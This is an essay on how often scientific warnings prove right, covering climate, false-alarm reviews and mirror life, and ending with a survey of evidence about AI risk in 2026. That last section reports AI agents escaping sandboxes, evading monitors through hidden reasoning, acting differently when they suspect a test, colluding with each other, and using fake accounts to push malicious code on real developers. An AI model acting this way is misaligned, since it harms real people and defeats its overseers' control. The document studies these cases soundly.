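Hansen later argued that scientists in general are too cautious. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he suggested that glaciologists were more worried about the ice sheets than they were willing to say in print. As an illustration, he wrote that if melting ice sheets raised the sea by 1 centimetre between 2005 and 2015, and each decade's rise was double the last, the total by 2095 would be about 5 metres (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 256 centimetres).

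The IPCC's 2007 report gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in ice flow. By 2021 its likely range for very high emissions had risen to 63 to 101 centimetres, and the IPCC could not rule out 2 metres. That supports Hansen's complaint about the 2007 range. His 5 metres still looks very unlikely. The ice sheets did add roughly 1 centimetre in the first decade, but one decade cannot show whether the amount is doubling.

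*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared earlier assessments with what happened later and found more cases in which scientists had predicted too little change than too much. It called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to professional norms. Because scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, a dramatic result has to meet a higher standard of proof than a dull one. One of the paper's examples was ozone loss over the Arctic. Michael Oppenheimer, who had testified beside Hansen in 1988, was one of its four authors.

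The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the phrase suggests. Brysse and colleagues did not choose their cases at random, and several involve ice, so a single gap in ice physics could explain more than one of them. Tests on other quantities have given mixed results. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues evaluated old temperature forecasts in 2020 and found that those that missed were split fairly evenly between too warm and too cool.

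Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, checked an IPCC forecast from the mid-1990s. Its middle estimate was a rise of almost 8 centimetres in thirty years, and the sea rose by about 9. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, and the total was nearly right partly because other errors offset that one. This fits the narrower claim that scientists were too cautious about ice.

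Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) looked at the wording instead of the numbers. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, they found that IPCC writers mostly chose terms from the middle of their confidence scale. This shows that IPCC writers are cautious, but to show that they are too cautious, someone would have to collect many statements that the IPCC had called "likely" and find that far more than two-thirds of them came true.

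### What overclaiming costs

On the other hand, scientists who claim too much may lose the public's trust, even in their sound claims. In 2007, the IPCC reported a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, a date that had no proper scientific source. It withdrew the statement in 2010, after critics had used it to attack the whole report.

Experiments suggest that false alarms lead people to make worse decisions, but that scientists can reduce this effect. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using computer advice that was sometimes wrong. People who received many false alarms made worse decisions. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but when the researchers added the probability of frost, people followed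 the advice more often and made better decisions.

Scientists seem to lose little trust when they express uncertainty in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal caveats reduced it more. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) found that Americans trusted scientists more when a sea-level forecast included a best and a worst case. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effect impossible to predict.

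These studies measured reactions over minutes, mostly to a single message, so they are weak evidence about a reputation built over years. But they suggest that Hansen could have given the senators a separate, lower figure for the cause without losing their trust. That would also have made it harder for reporters to apply the first figure to the cause.

Careful wording did not protect Rowland and Molina from attack. The Environmental Defense Fund reports that for a decade after their 1974 ozone paper, no university chemistry department invited Rowland to lecture, and that a trade magazine accused the two of being Soviet agents. The New Statesman (2012) reports that as late as 1992, a meteorologist who spoke just before Molina at a scientific forum called the ozone theory a sham.

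Rowland and Molina were also willing to weaken their own case in public. In 1976 they realised that they had been wrong to assume chlorine nitrate was too scarce to matter. They recalled that their correction delayed a nearly finished National Academy of Sciences report by about six months. The report appeared in two volumes, which Rowland summed up as "yes" and "but". He felt that the "yes" eased the pressure on him, Molina and Cicerone, who until then had had to defend the theory to legislators themselves.

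Bold statements can still get more attention than careful ones. According to Grist, 68 percent of Americans surveyed in the months after Hansen's testimony had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38 percent in 1981. Some of that increase must have come from the heat, the drought, and seven years of other news. By the end of 1988, members of Congress had introduced 32 climate bills, but none became law.

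## How often early warnings prove right

The ozone chemists and Hansen were right about the main danger, and the biologists' fear of ordinary laboratory bacteria was mostly mistaken. Three cases are far too few to show how often early warnings come true. Even in a random sample, two successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. A bigger problem is that this sample isn't random. People write about these cases because they are famous, which is partly a result of how they turned out.

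### What people remember

Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are sound. Suppose also that people remember 90 percent of the sound ones, because those end up in textbooks and treaties, but only 10 percent of the rest. They would then remember 18 sound warnings and 8 unsound ones. Since 69 percent of the warnings they remembered would be sound, they would think warnings more than three times as reliable as they are.

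Studying more cases would not correct the figure. If there were 1,000 warnings instead of 100, a historian could collect 260 remembered ones and would still find that 69 percent were sound, but would be much more confident in that wrong answer. Correcting it would require knowing how much more likely people are to remember a sound warning than an unsound one, and nobody has measured that.

The bias can also run the other way. A critic who collects scares might remember 90 percent of the unsound warnings and 10 percent of the sound ones. The critic's list would then contain 72 unsound warnings and 2 sound ones, and the critic would conclude that 97 percent of warnings are unsound.

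Prevention also makes it hard to tell whether a warning was right. In the 1990s programmers warned that software that stored the year as two digits would fail at the end of 1999. Companies and governments spent years fixing it, little went wrong, and many people now remember the warning as a false alarm. But the lack of trouble could mean either that the repairs prevented serious failures or that there was never much to prevent.

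### The 88 alleged false alarms

In the largest attempt to count false alarms, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner examined whether precaution leads regulators to act on risks that don't exist. (This is again Steffen Foss Hansen, not the climatologist.) Starting with the critics' lists, they searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and found 88. The European Environment Agency published an updated version by Hansen and Tickner in 2013.

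For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and only then at individual studies. Only four cases met their strict definition of a regulatory false positive, which requires both regulation and good later evidence that the risk did not exist. The table gives the verdicts on all 88 cases, counted from the list at the end of the 2013 chapter.

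| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, asbestos in schools, ozone depletion, global warming |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones, breast implants, genetically modified organisms |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
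| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Four out of 88 is about 5 percent, but this is not the share of warnings that prove false, because the 88 cases are accusations, most of them from four books. They leave out warnings that nobody disputed and false alarms that everyone has forgotten.

The review is better evidence about the critics. If its verdicts are right, nearly a third of the dangers that critics had dismissed were real, including two of this report's three main subjects. The ozone entry comes from the 1994 book *Eco-Sanity*, published a year before the ozone chemists received the Nobel Prize.

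Leaving out alarms that did not lead to regulation makes sense for studying whether regulators overreact, but less sense for measuring how often warnings are right, because it removes the false alarms that officials recognized in time. One example is the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested the two might be connected. Large studies then found no association, and in 2004 ten of the authors withdrew their support for that interpretation. British vaccination rates had fallen, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout, so the alarm was not a false positive under Hansen and Tickner's definition.

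The 11 unregulated cases cannot all be counted as false alarms, because one of them is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users. If all 11 were harmless, and the 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless too, false alarms would total 47 of the 88 cases, or 53 percent. The share of false alarms could therefore be anywhere from 5 percent to about half.

The undecided group is so large partly because it is hard to prove that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Many more must be harmless, so a rule that demands this kind of evidence will miss many false alarms. But some of the undecided verdicts seem to favor the critics too much. BSE is classed as undecided, although the European Environment Agency's own 2001 report had treated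 it as a real danger on which the British government acted too late.

Recombinant DNA is not in the table. The nearest entry is genetically modified organisms, which Hansen and Tickner class as undecided. Yet the fear of *E. coli* K-12 seems to meet their definition of a false alarm. The NIH imposed rules, and within a year specialists were confident that the strain could not become dangerous. Hansen and Tickner could reply that the rules also covered other bacteria and viral DNA, for which the evidence of safety was weaker. Still, the largest list of scientific false alarms omits the best-known candidate. The list includes only cases that someone in the literature had called a false alarm, and the biologists had largely withdrawn this alarm themselves.

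### The dispute over the count

Cox called the review an excellent idea badly carried out. He gave examples of reasons for which it had classed a risk as real:

- a company had contaminated its own product
- nobody knew of a safe level of exposure
- regulators had assumed the worst case, and the review treated their assumption as a measurement
- a study had found a statistical association, and the review treated it as a cause

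The last two are serious errors if the review made them often. Regulators deliberately choose cautious assumptions, for example about how much contaminated soil a child might eat, so a risk calculated from those assumptions may be far larger than the actual one.

Still, Cox's objection weakens the count of 28 real risks more than the figure of four false positives. A risk wrongly classed as real because the evidence was weak belongs with the undecided cases. It becomes a false positive only if there is also good evidence that it was harmless. Moving such cases out of the 28 would weaken the review's case against the critics.

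Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner replied in the same volume of the journal. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accepted that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and said they had set out their method so that others could repeat it. They also accepted that a wider definition of false positives could include official statements and campaigns that led people to take unnecessary precautions. But they still concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, their term for missed warnings.

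That comparison is the weakest part of the argument. The false negatives came mainly from the European Environment Agency's own case studies, which it chose to teach lessons about acting late. David Gee reports in the agency's *More or less precaution?* that only five of the 34 studies describe precautionary action. The false positives had to meet a strict definition, but an editor's interest was enough to include a false negative. However, the agency asked industry for examples of needless precaution for its 2001 volume and received no suitable ones, which is some evidence that clear cases are rare.

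### Warnings that failed

The mistaken warnings failed at different steps. With saccharin, the error was in extrapolating from rats to humans. The sweetener did cause bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label, but researchers later found that the mechanism appears to be peculiar to rats. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known this in 1977, which seems fair.

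Southern corn leaf blight destroyed much of the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return and in 1971 decided that farmers should plant more maize. The blight returned as forecast, but it did much less damage than expected, probably because the weather had changed.

Carl Sagan's warning about the Kuwait oil fires, which was outside the review's scope, proved wrong. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the astronomer and his colleagues warned that if Kuwait's oil wells burned for months, the smoke might rise high enough to spread across southern Asia, cool the ground and ruin harvests. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight, and crews did not put out the last fire until November. The sky over the Gulf went black at noon and temperatures there dropped by 4 to 6°C, but little of the smoke reached the stratosphere, and southern Asia escaped the damage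 Sagan had feared. He admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

Sagan's forecast depended almost entirely on how high the smoke would rise. Rain soon washes out smoke that stays low, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere can last for a year or more. Molina and Rowland's theory also required a pollutant to reach the stratosphere, but they had ruled out the likely ways CFCs might disappear first. Within a year or so, balloon instruments had found CFCs there. Sagan had no comparable evidence that the smoke would get that high, though his warning did have the advantage that anyone could check it within months.

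The harm false alarms do matters as well as their frequency. The 1976 swine flu programme cost the federal government over $100 million and the states about $24 million. Compensation and legal costs probably came to another $100 million, because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

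Hansen and Tickner put the cost of the 1957 pandemic at $7 billion and that of the 1968 pandemic at $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a loss as large as the one in 1957, spending about $225 million on it was worthwhile at a pandemic risk above roughly 3 percent. For a loss as large as the one in 1968, the threshold was roughly 6 percent. Most of the advisers had privately put the risk between 2 and 20 percent. Adjusting for inflation would lower the thresholds, and allowing for losses that a vaccine can't prevent would raise them. Still, these figures suggest that a warning with a one-in-ten chance of being right could have been worth acting on.

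### Thirty-one warnings from 1948 to 1971

A better way to estimate a success rate is to start with a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were clear. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came close to this in a 2004 book. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in 1977. Mazur judged them with another generation of evidence and found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

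That is a success rate of 58 percent. If the 31 were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 41 to 74 percent. But Lawless chose warnings that had become public controversies, which excluded any that nobody noticed. The sample is still much more useful than a few famous cases because it includes failures as well as successes.

Some of the verdicts are also debatable. The review counts the 1959 scare over cranberries treated with a weedkiller as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner class it as undecided.

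Mazur compared the warnings that proved true with those that did not. The best sign of a true warning was its source. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. If each kind of source had produced half of the 31 warnings, about 77 percent of the first group and 39 percent of the second would have been true. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. Hyped warnings were as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage.

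The ozone warning looked good by this test from the start because it was ordinary university research. The letter on recombinant DNA is harder to judge. Its signers came from leading institutions, but they were reporting a worry and had no finding to publish. Hansen was a government official presenting his own published research.

Mazur's signs have many exceptions. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT. She would have scored badly on source, because she wrote as a journalist despite having some scientific training, and on timing, because she published shortly after the cranberry scare and the thalidomide disaster. All 31 cases concerned health risks from technology, so the 58 percent may not apply to warnings about the climate or about something nobody has built yet.

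### Picking out sound warners in advance

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, tried to find a way to recognize "Cassandras", experts who correctly foresee a disaster but whom nobody believes. They studied seven disasters that an expert had predicted, including Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They used these cases to draw up a checklist, the Cassandra Coefficient, which covers the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. They applied it to seven living experts, among them James Hansen on sea-level rise and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI.

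Some of Clarke and Eddy's items are sensible, such as whether the person giving the warning has proven expertise and argues from data, and whether critics have answered the evidence or merely called the idea outlandish. They also point out that people tend to dismiss a predicted disaster because it has never happened before, which is a poor argument when a technology is new.

But all seven of the past experts were right, and Clarke and Eddy had no comparable group of mistaken experts to check. A trait helps to pick out sound warners only if it is less common among mistaken ones. Suppose that 20 percent of warnings are sound and that 80 percent of sound warners argue from data. If 80 percent of mistaken warners also do, a warner who argues from data still has only a 20 percent chance of being right. If only 40 percent of them do, the chance rises to 33 percent. The book gives no way to tell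 which is closer to the truth. Sagan was an expert, had calculations and faced critics, so he might well have scored highly in January 1991.

Many of the other items help explain why people ignore warnings. For example, each official may think that responding is someone else's job. But these items are not evidence that a warning is true, because officials ignore false warnings for the same reasons.

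The checklist is therefore more useful for deciding which warnings to investigate properly than which to believe. One of the seven later warnings, the journalist Laurie Garrett's about a pandemic, came true within three years. That is to the book's credit, but many public health experts had been giving the same warning.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024 scientists gave a warning that none of these methods can score yet. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that 38 biologists had called for a ban on research that could lead to a "mirror" microbe and had set out the risks in a 299-page technical report. A shorter version, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., 2024), appeared in the journal *Science*.

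Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. DNA, for example, is always right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Immune defences, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria mostly work by binding to molecules of a particular shape, so many of them might fail against it. The bacterium could then spread through people, livestock, crops and wild plants with little to stop it. Food would be one limit, because it could not easily use ordinary sugars and proteins, but it might live on nutrients that have no handedness.

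Like the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974, these biologists could describe how the harm would come about but had never observed it. But they gave their warning much earlier in the technology's development. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that it came at least a decade before anyone could build such an organism, and that some of the 38 had spent years working towards the technology. That makes it unlikely that they were exaggerating to advance their careers. They could still be wrong, since the biologists of 1974 also stopped their own experiments and yet overestimated the risk.

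Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that scientists first warned against mirror organisms in 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China went on to fund projects on mirror life, some as late as 2019. In July 2026, Ireland knew of no group still trying to make a mirror organism. He also quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" creating mirror life is a bad idea. Agreement was probably easier to reach than over CFCs because there was no product to withdraw and no large industry to object.

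Official bodies took up mirror life quickly. WHO (2026) published questions and answers about it in February. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's scientific advisers consider the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

Scientists still have to decide where research should stop. Mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions, which could make them useful as drugs. But laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. At the end of 2025, a group called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that such work could bring a mirror cell closer even if nobody intended it. At a debate covered in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser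 to the foundation that held it, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping framework. Banning the creation of living mirror cells would sacrifice very little today, but banning every step towards them could deprive patients of some useful medicines.

The forecast of when mirror life will become possible is probably only a rough judgement. In December 2024 the biologists said 10 to 30 years. Almost two years later, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, gave the same range. If the first estimate had been precise and nothing else had changed, the range should have fallen to about 8 to 28 years by then.

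If scientists keep to the limits that the 38 biologists asked for, nobody will find out whether mirror bacteria would have spread, so this warning cannot be counted as right or wrong.

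## The evidence behind AI warnings in 2026

Nobody can yet judge whether the warnings about AI are right, but researchers can study the technology while it develops. The warnings describe two kinds of catastrophe. In one, capable AI systems escape human control and people cannot regain it. In the other, people use such systems to cause mass harm, for example by developing a biological weapon. Neither has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, expert forecasts, and observations of current systems doing smaller things that might be steps towards one.

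### The argument from goals and capability

The argument about losing control starts from how companies build AI models. Developers do not write a model's aims into it directly. They train it by rewarding behaviour they like, and several different aims could produce the same behaviour. The reasoning then goes roughly like this:

1. A model may come out of training with aims that its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment.
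2. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more access and more resources, and without being switched off. A model that plans well will therefore tend to seek these things, whatever it is ultimately trying to do. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
3. If developers would retrain a model that showed such tendencies, a capable model has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it.
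4. If models become much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, people may be unable to stop them.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split a version of this argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
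| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity loses control | 40% |
| That outcome is a catastrophe for humanity's whole future | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Companies are now openly trying to build such systems, and treating the first two premises as certain while keeping his other numbers gives 10 percent.

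The result depends heavily on the third, fourth and fifth premises, for which there is little evidence. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, assigning these premises 20, 40 and 10 percent gives a result of 0.4 percent, while assigning each of them 80 percent gives 25 percent. The argument shows that the danger is coherent and does not require a malicious machine, but it cannot show which estimate is right.

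### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly and are most careful where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. In their view, a system usually gets control of something important because people give it that control, and people will first want to see it do smaller jobs reliably. A model that badly misread its instructions would fail at those smaller jobs, so people would not trust it with bigger ones.

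Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mostly on controls outside the model, such as limited permissions, audits, monitoring and ordinary computer security. They don't think safety depends on giving a model perfect aims. They regard a model that behaves well only during testing as an engineering problem to address during development and after release.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project argued in a 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that adoption was already much faster than this. Doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt.

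I think the disagreement over trust matters more than the one over speed.

Trying a model on small jobs first is a good safeguard only if its behavior there predicts its behavior on larger ones, and the third step of the argument gives a reason to doubt that. In 2026, agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) also gained access that nobody had given them. But several of those incidents began with weak containment, which is the kind of problem Narayanan and Kapoor's outside controls are meant to fix.

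### What experts expect

Survey estimates of how many specialists take the danger seriously depend a good deal on the question asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". That statement is mild enough that someone who put the risk at 1 percent could easily agree with it. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. This could be because studying the arguments persuades people, or because people who already worry are more likely to study them.

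A much larger survey by AI Impacts, from late 2023, is old for this field but shows how much wording matters. AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15 percent. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The averages were higher, at 16 and 19 percent, because a minority gave very large numbers.

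The low response rate adds another uncertainty. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If the figure was 45 percent but worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share among everyone contacted would be 29 percent, which is still too many to call the worry a fringe view.

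Superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate, have been less worried than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median specialist gave 3 percent. The institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6 percent. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason to give their low extinction estimate somewhat less weight, although someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is.

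Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past accidents and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe can do neither. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author is much more worried about AI than they are, expressed some sympathy with this argument. The author expected that if governments relaxed their standards of scientific evidence, vaccine bans would come sooner than thoughtful AI rules.

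### Tests of whether models stay inside their limits

Experiments can test parts of the argument directly. AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests models in insecure sandboxes. The researchers give a model a routine task in a sandbox they have deliberately weakened and place something outside it that would help with the task.

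Recent Claude models reached outside a weakened sandbox in a fifth to a third of scenarios, but went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39 percent for the older Mythos 5.

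The fall from 39 to 3 percent shows that greater capability does not always lead to this behaviour, since Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96 percent. This suggests that the behaviour comes more from unclear limits and eagerness to finish the task than from a settled aim to escape.

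Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so the percentages are not estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Even a low rate can produce many cases when companies run huge numbers of agents. At 3.1 percent, a million comparable temptations would lead to 31,000 cases.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, rather than whether they were inclined to, by telling them to try while a monitoring program checked their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

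The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, so the model got out undetected in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Together with Anthropic's results, this suggests that the newest models are less inclined to leave a sandbox but better at doing so unnoticed. The third step of the argument requires both inclination and ability, so only the first trend is reassuring.

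AISI also measured how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, which monitors often read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. These tests show what models can conceal but don't measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

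### Tests of help with weapons

The evidence on mass harm also comes mainly from company tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a test in which Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 on demanding research tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, more than seven times as long. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

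The tests show that the model greatly speeds up experts' work on paper, but not that a novice could carry out such work in a laboratory, where equipment and practical skill also matter. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel biological threats. Mowshowitz, an independent writer who reviews these documents closely, agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed it.

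There is some evidence that people have tried to use AI for bioweapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to do so with its models. An attempt may show intent, but it doesn't show that the person could have succeeded with the model's help.

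### Models that suspect a test

In any of the behavioural tests, a model may recognize that it is being tested, and its behaviour is then a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, though considering the possibility is weaker than believing it.

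Anthropic uses a narrower measure. Its investigators examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) compares the results across models. The table lists them beside the sandbox figures.

| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Suspicion of a test affected a choice |
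|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The two columns come from different tests, so they can only illustrate the problem. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios and never misbehaved in those. Its rate in the other scenarios would then be 5.4 percent (3.1 ÷ 0.57), far below 39 percent. But if it suspected a test in 96 percent of them, its rate in the remaining 4 percent could be as high as 78 percent. A result of 3.1 percent could therefore come from a model that rarely misbehaves or from one that usually misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

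A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse, because it has less reason to worry about consequences it thinks aren't real. In its guidance, Anthropic tells Claude that real consequences are always possible and that it should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much suspicion changes what Mythos 5.2 does, or in which direction.

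Researchers can check this by suppressing the internal activity linked to suspicion and rerunning the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose in some cases. The method is promising, but suppressing one pattern of activity may miss others with the same effect, or change the model in unrelated ways.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI examined the same events and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated.

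### Incidents that affected real people

Those events began as a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

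Nine out of 43 runs is 21 percent, but with so few, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. This rate applies only to one model doing one hacking exercise without its usual safeguards. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

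Two AI companies had reported similar incidents in July. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before the attack.

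The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model got into a real organization's systems. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that such events were rare at Anthropic. However, most of those transcripts probably came from settings where a model had no chance to do serious harm, and Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

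In all four cases Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because someone had misconfigured the environment. A person given the same false information might also have attacked a real company by mistake. Anthropic at first leaned towards this explanation. Mowshowitz reprints a critic's list of complaints that includes a letter to Congress, which blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" and was later partly withdrawn. By the end of August the company also found fault with the models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

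These are only the cases that companies and testers found and chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. A company that searches harder will report more cases. Finding a case can also take months. The fourth case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

The incidents are the best evidence for the second step of the argument. The models sought access as a means to an end, and in the cases Anthropic examined, that end was an ordinary assigned task rather than a hostile aim. But an agent that oversteps to finish a task may stop when the task is done, and the catastrophic scenario requires aims that last much longer. None of these incidents shows that a model had such aims or could have kept people from regaining control.

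### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

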